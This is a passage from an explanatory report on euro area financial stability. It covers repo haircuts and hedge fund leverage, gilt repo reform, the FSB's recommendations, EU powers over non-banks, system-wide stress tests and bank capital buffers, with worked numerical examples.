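4. It sells a futures contract, a promise to deliver such a bond later at a price fixed today. If that price exceeds the cost of buying the bond and financing it until then, the fund keeps the difference.

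If the difference comes to €0.10 over three months, the fund earns 0.1% on the bond, too little to be worthwhile, but 5% on its own €2. Traders call this a basis trade. In its May 2026 Review, the ECB put hedge funds' leverage in such trades at roughly 25 times their capital, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market*.

Leverage also multiplies losses. Suppose the fund has no futures contract and the price of its bonds falls by 1%, from €100 to €99. The fund still owes €98, so it has €1 of its own money left. With a 2% haircut, €1 supports only €50 of bonds, so the fund must sell €49 unless it can find cash elsewhere. With a 5% haircut, the fund would have started with €5 of its own money and would have €4 left. That is enough to hold €80 of bonds, so it would have to sell only €19.

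| Haircut | Leverage | Own money left after a 1% price fall | Forced sales per €100 of bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | €0 | €99 |
| 2% | 50 | €1 | €49 |
| 4% | 25 | €3 | €24 |
| 5% | 20 | €4 | €19 |
| 10% | 10 | €9 | €9 |

For each €100 of bonds, the forced sale in euros is the percentage fall in price multiplied by one less than the leverage ratio. Raising the haircut therefore helps most when it starts low. If prices fall 1%, raising it from 1% to 2% avoids €50 of sales, while raising it from 5% to 10% avoids only €10.

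These figures overstate the danger for a fund that has hedged, because its futures contract gains when the bond falls. It loses money only if the bond loses more than the contract gains. But with a 2% haircut, a difference of 0.2% costs the fund a tenth of its own money and forces it to sell almost €10 of bonds for every €100 it holds. Funds that had bet on French bonds in October 2026 lost money in this way.

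Lenders can also force sales when prices haven't moved. If the dealer raises the haircut from 2% to 4%, the fund's €2 can support only €50 of bonds, and it must sell the other €50. In what economists call a margin spiral, its sales lower the price, other lenders become nervous and raise their own haircuts, and more funds have to sell.

A legal minimum haircut would keep leverage down in calm markets, when competition between dealers pushes haircuts towards zero. It would also make sudden increases smaller, because a haircut that is already 4% has less far to rise. But it would leave dealers less discretion. A dealer who has chosen a 5% haircut can be patient with a good client whose cushion has shrunk to 4%. If the law required 5% throughout the loan, the dealer would have to demand the cash, so authorities would probably need a way to relax the rule in a crisis.

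### Hedge funds in euro area government bonds

Box 7 of the Review covers this market. Schmidt (2026), in *The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets*, uses repo data to study the funds. This is sensible because hedge funds publish little about what they own, whereas EU law has required firms in the EU to report their repos since 2020. Repo data still omit positions that funds take through futures and swaps, and bonds they buy without borrowing.

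Vujčić said that five large firms account for a substantial share of hedge funds' trading in European government debt, Hedgeweek reports. He added that earlier episodes of widening spreads had shown that the funds' positions could make price movements worse, although markets had then stabilised. According to the Review, a rapid exit by hedge funds could push yields up sharply even if the economy had changed little.

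Concentration in a few firms makes supervision easier, but it also means that one firm's decision can move the market. A 2024 ECB blog post drew attention to the spread of "pod" structures, in which a hedge fund divides its money among many small teams. Each team typically has a strict loss limit, and managers cut its positions when it reaches that limit. A team may therefore sell well before any lender asks for cash. Higher haircuts would help here only indirectly, by making each team's positions smaller to begin with.

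Hedge funds accounted for 56% of the volume of euro area government bonds traded on the electronic platform Tradeweb in 2023, up from 26% in 2018, according to Finadium's *ECB blog*, a summary of the same post. Their share of trading can exceed their share of ownership, because a hedge fund may trade the same bond several times in a week, while a pension fund may buy one and keep it for twenty years. The figures suggest that an insurer selling in a hurry is now quite likely to sell to a hedge fund, or to a dealer who expects to sell to one.

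Hedge funds also deal with only a few banks. In 2024 five euro area banks accounted for 64% of repo borrowing from hedge funds, though the ECB thought these exposures were gradually becoming more diversified. *Hedge funds shake up the euro zone's $10 trillion government bond market* (Reuters, 2024) described a market that was already changing that spring. An ECB spokesperson said at the time that the ECB supported global efforts to strengthen hedge fund rules, so Vujčić's request continued an existing policy and made it somewhat more specific.

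### Why dealers lend without a haircut

Dealers often lend hedge funds the full value of a bond (a zero haircut). *Unpacking repo haircuts and their implications for leverage*, a BIS bulletin by Hermes, Schmeling and Schrimpf, finds that hedge funds commonly borrow with a zero haircut and that the largest funds get the lowest haircuts. A 2022 pilot study by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) looked at repos that two parties arrange directly with each other. Zero haircuts applied to 70% of the outstanding amount, according to the OFR's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025).

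By the arithmetic above, a zero haircut would allow unlimited leverage, but the OFR cautions that leverage may still be limited. There are legitimate reasons for setting a haircut at zero.

Many repos serve purposes other than raising cash. A trader who has sold a particular bond short, for example, must borrow that bond to deliver it, and lends cash in order to get it. Hermes and colleagues find that haircuts vary with these motives. ICMA's *Demystifying Repo Haircuts* (2025), written on behalf of the repo industry, explains that dealers generally apply no haircut to each other, particularly on automatic trading platforms, where haircuts would make it harder to match orders.

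The more important reason is that a dealer may consider all of a client's positions with it together. Suppose a fund has borrowed against €100 of bonds and has also sold €100 of futures on the same bonds through the same dealer. If bond prices fall, the dealer's collateral loses value, but the fund gains about as much on its futures. The dealer can demand one payment to cover the remaining risk and charge no haircut on the repo. In a February report on repo markets, the FSB (2026) names this netting as a possible cause of low haircuts, but it also lists low haircuts and the repeated reuse of the same collateral among the ways leverage can build up.

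In *Proportionate margining for repo transactions*, Kahn and McCormick start from the premise that margin is meant to protect a lender against the borrower's default. If lenders set it properly, it reflects the risk they run, so a flat minimum of 2% on every repo would be too high for a well-hedged client and might be too low for a reckless one.

This is a good argument against a crude rule, but it depends on dealers doing the netting. The Bank of England found that some dealers had offered favourable terms without netting the client's portfolio or taking margin across its positions. Several smaller banks applied a zero haircut to all their repos in British government bonds (gilts). These findings, reported in Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*, are the best evidence for a minimum haircut, because they show that some lenders lack the protection on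 which the industry bases its defence of zero haircuts.

Even a careful dealer protects only itself, and not the other owners of the bonds that its client may have to sell.

### The Bank of England's gilt repo plans

The Bank of England is well ahead of the ECB. It published a discussion paper on minimum haircuts and greater use of central clearing in September 2025, and after reading the industry's responses it concluded in April 2026 that further action was needed. *Gilt edged resilience*, a later Bank of England speech, said that "doing nothing is not an option". The Bank is working with the Financial Conduct Authority and taking advice from the Treasury and the Debt Management Office, which sells the government's bonds and would be the first to notice if hedge funds stopped buying them.

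The minimum haircut would apply only to repos that do not go through a clearing house. In June 2026 a senior official promised that the Bank would calculate the haircut across a client's whole portfolio (Pielichata, 2026, *We won't copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK*), which concedes the industry's argument about netting. A fund with matching positions might have to post little more collateral than it does now, and the rule would mainly affect funds with one-sided bets and dealers who had not been checking.

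A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, so each side owes money only to the clearing house. It collects initial margin, which serves much the same purpose as a haircut. A dealer that has lent £100 to one client and borrowed £100 from another normally has to show both amounts on its balance sheet, but it can often offset them if both trades go through the same clearing house. The Bank estimates that more clearing could free up to £19 billion of dealers' capacity in normal conditions and £24 billion under stress.

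That would help if demand for repo loans exceeded what dealers were willing and able to provide, a problem that haircuts can't solve. A Bank of England exercise that simulated a severe shock found that this could happen, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026). But £24 billion is only about an eighth of dealers' net repo lending to hedge funds and other important non-banks, which has doubled since 2023 to £200 billion.

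As a rough estimate, a 2% minimum haircut would require borrowers to put up £4 billion of their own money if the whole £200 billion were currently borrowed without a haircut. The true figure could be higher, because £200 billion is a net amount and funds borrow more in total, or lower, because some funds already face haircuts and others would benefit from the portfolio calculation. Large hedge funds could raise sums like this if they had time, but they might not manage it in a week when bond prices were falling, so a new minimum would have to be phased in during a calm period.

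Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to the Bank's concern. Losses on French government bonds led some fund managers to cut other positions, including in the gilt repo market, even though nothing had gone wrong with gilts. The effect was small, and the Bank of England reports that gilt and gilt repo markets functioned well. It also reports that hedge funds' net repo borrowing has fallen somewhat since July, though their leverage is still high by historical standards.

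In a speech that the Bank published on 30 November, Matt Roberts-Sklar pointed out that gilt repo had also held up through the tariff turmoil of April 2025 and the start of the war in the Middle East. He called this encouraging but no reason to stop seeking greater resilience. The Bank intends to set out its preferred package in the first half of 2027.

### The Financial Stability Board's part

Vujčić's wording closely follows international advice. In 2025 the FSB recommended that authorities consider greater central clearing and minimum haircuts or margins for uncleared repos, according to the Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2025). FSB recommendations are not binding, and a government can comply with this one by considering a measure and then rejecting it.

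The FSB's 2015 framework set minimum haircuts for uncleared loans from banks to non-banks, but it exempted loans secured by government bonds, which regulators then regarded as the safest collateral. The present proposals would extend minimum haircuts to these loans. Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, has gone further than the FSB and called for an end to zero haircuts on government debt. The Bank of England's *FSR press conference transcript* (2025) records a journalist putting this demand to the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden.

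The FSB also plans to consult on transparency, which would address a different weakness. A dealer knows how much it has lent to a fund, but may not know how much the fund has borrowed from other dealers for the same bet. In 2021 the American investment firm Archegos built up very large positions in a few shares through several banks, and when it collapsed the banks together lost more than $10 billion. A minimum haircut gives each lender some protection even if it knows nothing about the fund's other loans. Better disclosure would let lenders charge riskier clients more, and might make a high minimum unnecessary. But the FSB says that leverage in repo markets is particularly difficult to measure.

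### Do haircuts jump in a crisis?

A week after the Review came out, Neamtu (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, published *The Surprising Stability of Hedge Fund Repo Haircuts*, whose evidence seems to weaken the case for intervention. The paper studied haircuts on hedge funds' repos cleared through the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, the main clearing house for US government bonds. According to Knab (2026), in *Margin spiral myth*, these haircuts stayed flat through the panic of March 2020, the rise in interest rates in 2022, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the tariff shock of 2025.

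If haircuts don't rise in a crisis, lenders are not setting off the margin spiral that many economists feared. Evidence from four quite different shocks is also stronger than evidence from one. But the finding is about cleared repos, while the proposals in Britain are about uncleared ones. A clearing house sets its margins by formula under published rules, whereas a dealer lending directly to a fund can change its terms whenever the loan comes up for renewal, which may be the next day. Most of the uncleared repos in the OFR's pilot had a haircut of zero, which can only stay the same or go up.

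Haircut data also cover only the loans that lenders agreed to make. A worried dealer might keep its haircut at 2% but lend half as much, or refuse to renew the loan. Either way, the fund would still have to sell bonds.

Most importantly, funds can be forced to sell even when haircuts don't change. In the example above, the fund had to sell €49 of bonds after a 1% fall in price, though its haircut was 2% throughout. Hedge funds sold US government bonds heavily in March 2020, one of the episodes in which Neamtu found that haircuts stayed flat. Low and stable haircuts benefit borrowers, but they also mean that leverage is as high just before a crisis as at any other time.

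The study is perhaps best read as evidence for central clearing, so it matters how much of the market clearing can cover. In the United States, the share of Treasury repos that were centrally cleared reached at least 72% around the end of 2025 and then fell, for hedge funds as well as other participants, according to OFR's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026). The decline suggests that firms can clear most of their repos but often prefer not to when they have the choice. Clearing will become compulsory there in June 2027.

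*Central clearing and the growing presence of non-bank financial intermediation*, an ECB article by O'Donnell and Tamburrini, finds that non-banks' activity in government bond repos has grown rapidly in the euro area, mainly in the uncleared part of the market and especially among investment funds. The Federal Reserve's reassuring result therefore applies least to the fastest-growing part of the European market.

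### Who would buy the bonds instead?

Governments are selling a great deal of debt, and hedge funds are among the most willing buyers. Economists at the Bank of Canada studied individual bids at Canadian government bond auctions and found that hedge funds would accept lower yields than other investors, according to Finadium's *BoC*. Hedge funds' share of the bidding also grew as the country's debt grew. Their business depends on volume and leverage, so a larger supply of bonds gives them more to trade, whereas an insurer buys only what it needs. Although the study covers only Canada, hedge funds have much the same incentives in the euro area.

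Higher haircuts would make this business less profitable. Suppose a fund wants to earn 10% a year on its own money and can borrow in the repo market at 3%. A hedged bond position would have to return 3.14% a year to be worth holding with a 2% haircut, and 3.35% with a 5% haircut. If hedge funds set the price of every bond, the government would pay up to 0.21 percentage points more to borrow. They don't, so the actual increase would be smaller, and smaller still with a minimum haircut of 1% or 2% calculated across a portfolio. In return, yields should jump less in a sell-off. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a country such as France, but nobody has shown how much of October's rise in French yields a minimum haircut would have prevented.

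In October hedge funds also warned that the British reforms could have unintended consequences, as the title of Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress* indicates. Bond traders told the Bank of England that its plans would "concentrate risks", according to City AM's *Bank of England gilt shake-up would ‘concentrate risks’ in market meltdown*. This is a familiar complaint about clearing. If everyone trades through one clearing house, its failure would be a disaster, and its margin calls reach everyone on the same day. Jillien Flores of the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, supports wider access to clearing as long as clearing remains voluntary.

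Business may also move to avoid a minimum haircut. A hedge fund registered in the Cayman Islands, with a manager in New York, can finance a French bond through a dealer in London. If only euro area banks had to charge the minimum, their competitors elsewhere could take the client, and the French bonds would be just as exposed to a forced sale. The fund might also replace the repo with a swap that pays it the return on the bond. This risk gives the ECB good reason to wait for the Bank of England and design its own rule alongside it. However, a minimum that applied only to uncleared repos would encourage funds to move to clearing, which the authorities want.

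### What EU law already allows

EU law gives authorities more power over funds' leverage than over haircuts. The directive on alternative fund managers, which covers hedge funds, requires managers to set a leverage limit for each fund and to be able to show that the limit is reasonable. Managers report their funds' leverage to the national authority and give more detail if a fund's exposure is above three times its net assets.

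The authority must notify ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board before it imposes a lower limit under Article 25 of the directive. ESMA then gives its opinion, which the authority may reject if it explains why.

Ireland has used this power to cap the leverage of property funds. In 2024 Ireland and Luxembourg also used it for funds that help British pension schemes match their liabilities, which had been at the centre of the gilt crisis of September 2022. Each of these funds must now be able to survive a rise of three percentage points in British yields without losing all its investors' money. A ten-year bond would then lose roughly 24% of its value, so an unhedged fund holding only those bonds could have leverage of up to about four. A similar test of hedge funds' trades would be far stricter than a 5% haircut, unless it took account of their hedges.

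Funds sold to the public under the UCITS rules face tighter limits. They may borrow up to 10% of their assets, and only temporarily. Their exposure through derivatives normally cannot exceed their net assets, but a fund may instead use a limit based on its estimated possible losses. This alternative allows a fund with many offsetting positions to hold very large amounts of derivatives. Some UCITS funds use it to follow hedge fund strategies. The ECB examined these funds' leverage in a box in its November 2025 Review.

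The main gap in Article 25 is that it applies only to managers in the EU, while many of the largest hedge funds in euro area government bonds have managers in London or the United States. These managers must report to EU authorities if they market their funds to EU investors, but the leverage limits do not apply to them. Even if an authority used the power fully, it could therefore leave the five firms that worry Vujčić largely unaffected.

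A rule for lenders would reach further, but the EU has no general minimum haircut for repos. It has not adopted the international minimums, which exempt government bonds, and has so far only asked the European Banking Authority, the EU agency for bank regulation, to report on whether it should. Until the law changes, the ECB can act only as a bank supervisor, for example by requiring more capital from a bank that manages its loans to hedge funds badly. But dealers that the ECB does not supervise could still offer hedge funds better terms.

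## Non-banks as a whole: system-wide rules, data and supervision

Vujčić argued that Europe should have more market-based finance, but that a larger role for non-banks "must go hand in hand with stronger systemwide safeguards", as Morningstar quotes him. He presented his requests about withdrawal terms, liquidity buffers and hedge fund borrowing as some of those safeguards.

### Why Europe wants more market-based finance

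Morningstar reports that policymakers think a shortage of money for risky new businesses is a main reason Europe has failed to develop and sell new technologies on the scale of the United States and China. European companies rely heavily on bank loans, and banks are badly placed to finance start-ups. If a bank lends €1 million to each of ten start-ups for a year at 8% interest, and two of them fail and repay nothing, it earns €640,000 in interest from the other eight but loses €2 million. An investor who instead buys €1 million of shares in each company also loses €2 million on the failures. But if the investor's shares in one of the survivors become worth €15 million, the investor gains €14 million, while the bank would get only €80,000 in interest from the same company.

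The EU hopes to raise more of this money through the savings and investments union, the successor to the "capital markets union" it began in 2015. In its May 2026 Review, the ECB welcomed several parts of the project, including new rules for long-term investment funds, a reform of venture and growth capital funds, and changes to encourage insurers and pension funds to invest more in private companies. It also supported work to remove barriers for fund managers who operate across borders.

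If the project succeeds, more will depend on non-banks. Their assets were already more than three times the euro area's annual output in 2024, according to the ECB blog post *Financial intermediation beyond banks* (Haas, Holthausen and Madouros, 2024). A company that sells bonds instead of borrowing from a bank needs investors to buy new ones when the old ones fall due. If funds are selling heavily at that time, the company may have to pay much more interest or cut its investment. The ECB also warns that more integrated markets carry a higher risk of contagion between countries. For example, a panic among savers in Finland can hurt a Portuguese company with Finnish investors, even though having those investors gives it some protection against a banking crisis in Portugal.

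The two halves of the bargain are less connected than Vujčić's phrase suggests. Venture capital funds usually lock up their investors' money for about ten years and borrow little, so they pose few of the dangers he described. Europe could have many more of them without changing any rule on hedge funds or money market funds.

The halves do conflict where the EU wants savers to own assets that are hard to sell. The ECB welcomes the revised regulation on European Long-Term Investment Funds, which can allow funds that hold private loans or property to be open-ended. But in the same section of the May Review, the ECB cites this regulation as an example of a recent change that the EU may need to reconsider.

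### How three careful firms can cause a fire sale

Suppose an investment fund, an insurer and a hedge fund each own €200 million of a large company's bonds, and every €40 million of sales in a week lowers the price by 1%. A rating agency downgrades the company. The investment fund's investors withdraw money, the insurer has to hold more capital against the bonds, and the hedge fund's lender demands more collateral. In response, each decides to sell €40 million of the bonds.

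Each firm's supervisor has checked that the firm could do this at a loss of about 1%, and all three firms are within their limits. But together they sell €120 million, and the price falls by 3%. If the hedge fund has leverage of ten on its remaining €160 million of bonds, a 1% fall would force it to sell about €14 million more to keep its leverage at ten. A 3% fall forces it to sell about €43 million, which is more than it sold the first time, and the other two firms lose money again. The insurer's plan may have relied on hedge funds to buy its bonds.

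Each supervisor assessed its own firm correctly but assumed that the rest of the market would behave normally. That assumption is reasonable when one firm is in trouble, but not when a shock hits all three.

One of the ECB's proposals is to regulate activities as well as types of firm. A minimum haircut, for example, can apply to a loan whoever the borrower is, which makes the rule harder to avoid. Francesco Mazzaferro, head of the ESRB's secretariat, told a European Parliament committee that authorities should be able to limit lending to highly indebted companies whether or not the lender is a bank, according to Finadium's *ESRB touts “system-wide” regulation for non-bank risk*. If the limit covered only banks, private credit funds could make the same loans.

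Preparing for margin calls is another problem that several sectors share. In 2024 the FSB recommended that non-banks prepare better for these sudden demands for cash or collateral, and the ECB noted in May 2026 that the EU had yet to act on this. A euro area pension fund that owns American shares, for example, may hedge against a fall in the dollar. If the dollar rises instead, the shares are worth more in euros, but the fund has to pay cash on its hedge within days. Insurers and investment funds with similar hedges must pay at the same time, and they may all sell the same bonds to raise the cash.

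### What the ECB wants changed

The ECB gives keeping markets liquid under stress as the reason for its "macroprudential lens" in the title of section 4.4 of the November Review. In the corresponding title in May, it described stronger frameworks as "key to developing EU capital markets". The change suggests that the ECB had become more concerned with the effects of widespread selling, which would be understandable a month after the French bond sell-off. The ECB had set out its detailed requests in the May Review and in a report that month by a task force of euro area central banks.

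One of the ECB's requests is for reciprocation, in which a country applies another country's measure to its own firms. This already happens with some bank rules. Ireland's 2022 leverage limit for property funds covers Irish funds that own Irish property, so a Luxembourg fund that buys an office block in Dublin can still borrow more. Under reciprocation, Luxembourg could apply the Irish limit to that fund too. The ECB wants reciprocation to be mainly voluntary, on the same comply-or-explain terms as the ESRB's recommendations. Those terms impose only a mild obligation, as the European Commission's response on money market funds showed.

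The ECB also wants the securities regulator ESMA to have "top-up" powers, which Haas and colleagues describe as powers to request that countries introduce macroprudential measures. ESMA would use them in collaboration with national authorities and after consulting the ESRB. At present, ESMA's opinions on national leverage limits are not binding. The ECB can already top up national capital buffers for banks, but it is asking for ESMA to have a similar power over funds. This is some evidence that the ECB isn't simply trying to enlarge its own role, though its President would still have a say as chair of the ESRB.

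In a separate but related request, the ECB called in May for closer supervision at EU level, with better coordination and more power for ESMA to make national supervisors treat similar firms alike. Finadium reports that Mazzaferro went somewhat further and asked the EU to assess how its own agencies could directly supervise the cross-border firms that matter most to the system. A single supervisor for a fund group active in ten countries would see all of the group's funds, but it would also need data on insurers and hedge funds to see which of them own the same bonds.

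### Data that authorities cannot combine

In the bond example, the fund might report to a regulator in Luxembourg, the insurer to one in Germany and the hedge fund's manager to one in London. Each regulator would know about only one €200 million holding, and none would know that the three firms were likely to sell together.

In May the ECB asked for changes to EU law so that euro area authorities could exchange data on non-banks quickly, including across borders. It also wants a central system for accessing the data, although national authorities would continue to collect it. Mazzaferro made a similar request and promised firms that they would have less to report. The two aims are compatible because a fund often sends much the same information to several authorities in different formats. If the authorities could share it, the fund might need to send it only once.

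The ECB considers private credit a particular problem because some information cannot be shared when nobody has collected it. It wants EU law to create a separate category for private credit funds, which would make them easier to identify and compare. The EU's leverage limits for such lending apply to funds that meet the legal definition of a loan origination fund. A fund that mainly buys loans made by others may fall outside that definition, and so outside the limits. The ECB has asked supervisors to find out what share of private credit funds fall outside.

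Some investors are outside fund rules. Haas and colleagues want authorities to have better data on family offices, the private firms that manage the wealth of very rich families. Archegos, which collapsed in 2021, was a family office.

### System-wide stress tests

A system-wide stress test examines what happens when many kinds of firm respond to the same shock, whereas an ordinary one checks whether a single firm or sector could survive a recession or market crash. The Bank of England ran the best-known system-wide test with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other funds. It described a shock, and each firm reported what it would sell and where it would look for cash. The Bank combined the answers, estimated the effect on markets and asked the firms to respond again, but it did not pass or fail any of them.

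In the bond example, the first round would show €120 million of sales, where each firm had expected only its own €40 million. The second round would show how much more the hedge fund had to sell after a 3% fall.

EU authorities disagree more about how to run such tests than about whether to run them. In 2025, Mazzaferro wrote that the British method would be hard to use across the EU because it takes a lot of work and coordination between many countries. The ESRB therefore planned to develop a "top-down" test, in which a model simulates how firms react. The ECB's simulation of gates and levies in its May Review was a limited exercise of this kind. François Haas of the Banque de France wrote in the same magazine issue as Mazzaferro that France's central bank and its regulators of banks, insurers and markets were already running an exercise based on the British approach.

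A model is easier to rerun, but its designers have to assume how an insurer or a hedge fund would behave in a panic, which is much of what the authorities want to learn. Haas suggests using firms' answers in national exercises to improve the models. This seems better, because one careful exercise in France could correct assumptions that the ESRB would otherwise apply to the whole EU. Still, an EU test would leave out important dealers and hedge funds in London and New York unless they agreed to take part. The ECB acknowledges that risks from leverage need a global approach.

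### From the 2024 consultation to the 2026 Review

In May 2024 the European Commission opened a consultation on whether EU rules dealt adequately with the systemic risks of non-banks. The Eurosystem, made up of the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area, replied that November. As Haas and colleagues summarised the reply, it asked the EU to:

- adopt the international reforms for money market funds and open-ended funds quickly;
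- give authorities a small number of new powers over funds' liquidity mismatch and leverage;
- introduce system-wide stress tests and improve access to data;
- set up reciprocation and give ESMA top-up powers.

The ECB was still calling for nearly all of this in 2026. Mazzaferro writes that the ESRB, in its response to the same consultation, argued for regulating activities as well as firms, and for closer supervision as markets integrate.

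In his Euro Finance Week speech in November 2025, the ECB's de Guindos called for a stronger macroprudential framework for non-banks, Insurance Journal reported. On 3 December, Christine Lagarde, speaking as chair of the ESRB, asked for a system-wide perspective, fewer regulatory gaps and reliable data, according to the Debrecen Sun.

The Commission published a package of proposals on market integration the next day. The package would give ESMA direct supervision of important trading venues and some other market infrastructure. It would also give ESMA a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of large fund managers, though national authorities would remain in charge.

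The ECB issued a formal opinion on the proposals on 9 April 2026. In its May Review, it supported more integrated supervision but argued that this should be accompanied by a review of the macroprudential framework and amendments to the two main fund directives. The proposals evidently covered integration more fully than the danger of everyone selling at once. The ECB's renewed call in November suggests that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments had not yet granted the missing powers.

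### Who should decide

Luxembourg and Ireland have the EU's largest fund industries and have long resisted giving ESMA more power over them. National supervisors know their funds well, can visit them easily and answer to a government if something goes wrong. A distant agency might impose a measure designed for German property funds on Irish ones that work quite differently. The two countries could also lose jobs and tax revenue if a central supervisor made them less attractive to fund managers.

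The argument about local knowledge is weaker for macroprudential measures than for everyday supervision, because a country that hosts funds may bear little of the damage they cause. If Luxembourg funds dump an Italian company's bonds, they can hurt the company and its workers in Italy, whom Luxembourg's supervisor has no particular duty to protect.

In April 2024, Ireland and Luxembourg set matching limits on funds for British pension schemes, showing that countries can coordinate without a central power. But they did so more than 18 months after the gilt crisis exposed the problem, and only two countries needed to agree. Coordination would be harder if such funds were spread across ten countries.

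Opinion is also divided within the countries that host funds. Vasileios Madouros, who co-wrote the 2024 blog post, was a deputy governor of Ireland's central bank, which supervises Irish funds. He also co-chaired the task force that prepared the Eurosystem's reply, which requested powers that Irish ministers might one day have to vote on. Ireland and Luxembourg, which together have under 2% of the EU's population, could not block a law granting those powers by themselves, because a blocking minority in the Council normally needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the population.

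Fund managers also complain that central banks want to treat funds like banks. Haas and colleagues reply that the rules "cannot – and should not" simply copy those for banks, and Finadium quotes Mazzaferro as calling the idea a "myth". They are right about the content of the rules, since nobody at the ECB has proposed that an ordinary bond fund hold capital against losses, which its investors bear anyway. But the complaint has some basis, because reciprocation and top-up powers both have close equivalents in bank regulation.

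In a January 2026 speech, the Secretary General of the FSB answered "both yes and no" to whether authorities should regulate non-banks like banks. He argued that money market funds resemble bank deposits closely enough to need similar liquidity rules, but that private credit and hedge funds resemble them much less. He thought the case for bank-like rules grows stronger when central banks have to rescue markets, or when they offer non-banks a permanent source of emergency cash. If the ECB opened its balance sheet to non-banks, which Vujčić suggested it could discuss, the industry may therefore get more regulation along with more protection.

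The Secretary General wanted tailored rules, though not necessarily lighter ones. He admitted that using a single term for all non-banks had hampered the FSB's work. Money market funds and some insurers and pension funds, which generally borrow little, feared that the FSB would treat them like hedge funds when it studied leverage. The FSB later narrowed its work on data to leveraged trading in government bonds, and then to hedge funds. That is an awkward precedent for a sector-wide "lens", though the ECB can reasonably answer that authorities need to look at all non-banks to identify which few to regulate.

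Respondents to the FSB's consultation on leverage also warned that broad rules could drive money from regulated funds into riskier channels that authorities watch less closely. This is plausible, and it's one reason the ECB wants rules to cover activities and wants to collect data on family offices. Opponents can cite a joint report by the ECB and the ESRB, which found that links between banks and non-banks were significant but did not currently pose "acute" risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*. But that finding concerns links with banks, and the three firms in the bond example could cause a fire sale without owing any bank enough to endanger it.

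Neither side has much evidence on what new rules would cost. The FSB's Secretary General said that many claims about non-bank regulation needed rigorous research, and he invited academics to do it. Shared data and system-wide stress tests would help with that research, and governments could agree to them without first settling how much power ESMA should have. If a test showed that the market kept working while funds, insurers and hedge funds all sold, the industry would also have a good argument against further powers.

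## Banks: keeping capital buffers and strengthening cyber defences

For banks, the ECB mainly wants national authorities to keep the capital buffers and household borrowing limits they already have, with some room to adjust them. It also wants banks to defend themselves better against cyberattacks. Banks need both because capital can absorb the cost of an attack but can't get a payment system running again.

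The ECB had made almost the same request about buffers and borrowing limits in November 2025, according to Finadium's summary of that edition, *ECB*. EconoTimes reports that in his 2 December speech, the ECB's *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026), Vujčić said rising risks and increasingly complex challenges were testing the financial system's resilience.

### How a releasable buffer works

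Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts a safe mortgage for less than a loan to a start-up. The rules require capital of 10% of that amount plus a releasable buffer of 2%, or €12 billion in total. The bank has €13 billion of capital, then loses €2 billion in a recession, which leaves it with €11 billion, or 11%.

The bank can legally use its buffer, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses, and its investors may become alarmed. Like the money market fund managers who would not use their liquid assets, it may prefer to protect its ratio. To get back to 12% without raising new capital, it has to cut its risk-weighted assets to about €91.7 billion. If its loans count for half their face value on average, it has to lend about €17 billion less. Other banks will be cutting back too, and companies that can't renew their loans may fail and cause further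 losses.

If the authority releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 10% and the bank has €1 billion to spare. It can recognise its losses and carry on lending.

An authority can release the countercyclical buffer, the main buffer of this kind, overnight, but it normally gives banks a year's notice of an increase. Lithuania's rise from 1% to 1.25%, for example, takes effect only in August 2027. (Cyprus is instead using a 1% systemic risk buffer, from 31 December 2026.) A country that lowers its countercyclical buffer in a good year may therefore have nothing to release when a recession comes. In March 2020, most euro area countries had little or nothing to release because their countercyclical buffers were at or near zero.

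EconoTimes reports that the ECB sees no reason to release buffers now, because widespread losses have not emerged and the requirements are not holding back lending. In July the Governing Council left room for targeted changes if systemic risks change persistently, as long as resilience does not fall materially. An authority could presumably replace a fixed buffer with a releasable one of the same size, but a general cut would be unlikely to meet the resilience condition.

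The ECB also wants countries to keep their limits on household borrowing as housing markets rise and fall, and it thinks those with faster house price growth may need tighter limits. Governments are likely to face pressure to loosen them while interest rates are rising. Take a household that brings home €3,500 a month and may spend at most 35% of it on a 30-year mortgage. It can borrow about €291,000 at an interest rate of 3%, but only about €242,000 at 4.5%. That is a sixth less under the same law, and first-time buyers will ask why. Many countries soften such limits by letting banks exceed them on a fixed share of new loans, which seems better than dropping a limit just as repayments become harder to afford.

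### What banks lend to non-banks, and borrow from them

The available figures support the ECB's view that banks have little direct exposure to AI companies. EconoTimes reports that by June 2026 euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries. About €11 billion of this was undrawn, but it still counts because companies in trouble tend to use their credit lines while they can. If banks lost half of the €24.3 billion, the loss would be about €12 billion, while the largest euro area banks together earn well over €100 billion a year. The total leaves out some financing that banks book outside the euro area.

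Lending to non-banks is larger and harder to measure. European banks, including British ones, disclosed €120 billion of private credit exposure for the first quarter of 2026 (Walker, 2026, *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure*). Deutsche Bank and Barclays reported the most, but gaps in reporting make banks hard to compare. A bank that reports a small figure may define private credit narrowly.

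Banks also lend through repos and securities loans. *European banks' SFT exposures jump 14% to record €881bn* (Walker, 2026) reports that these exposures rose 14% to a record €881 billion at 29 European banks. The total covers all borrowers, including other banks, and securities back most of this lending, so it is a poor measure of how much banks would lose if hedge funds failed. It better indicates how much short-term lending banks could withdraw from the market if they became nervous.

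Non-banks also fund banks by keeping deposits with them, lending to them in repos and buying their bonds and short-term paper. In its November 2025 Review, the ECB warned that these growing links could expose weaknesses in banks' funding when markets are under stress. A fund that has to repay its own investors may withdraw €500 million from a bank in one day, whereas it would take thousands of ordinary savers to withdraw that much.

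Existing rules partly deal with this. Banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. They must generally assume that financial firms will withdraw all their short-term deposits, and that households will withdraw about 5% of most insured savings. A bank with €10 billion of short-term deposits from funds therefore needs about €10 billion of liquid assets against them. Those assets should cover the first month of withdrawals, but the bank must then find other lenders, who will probably charge more.

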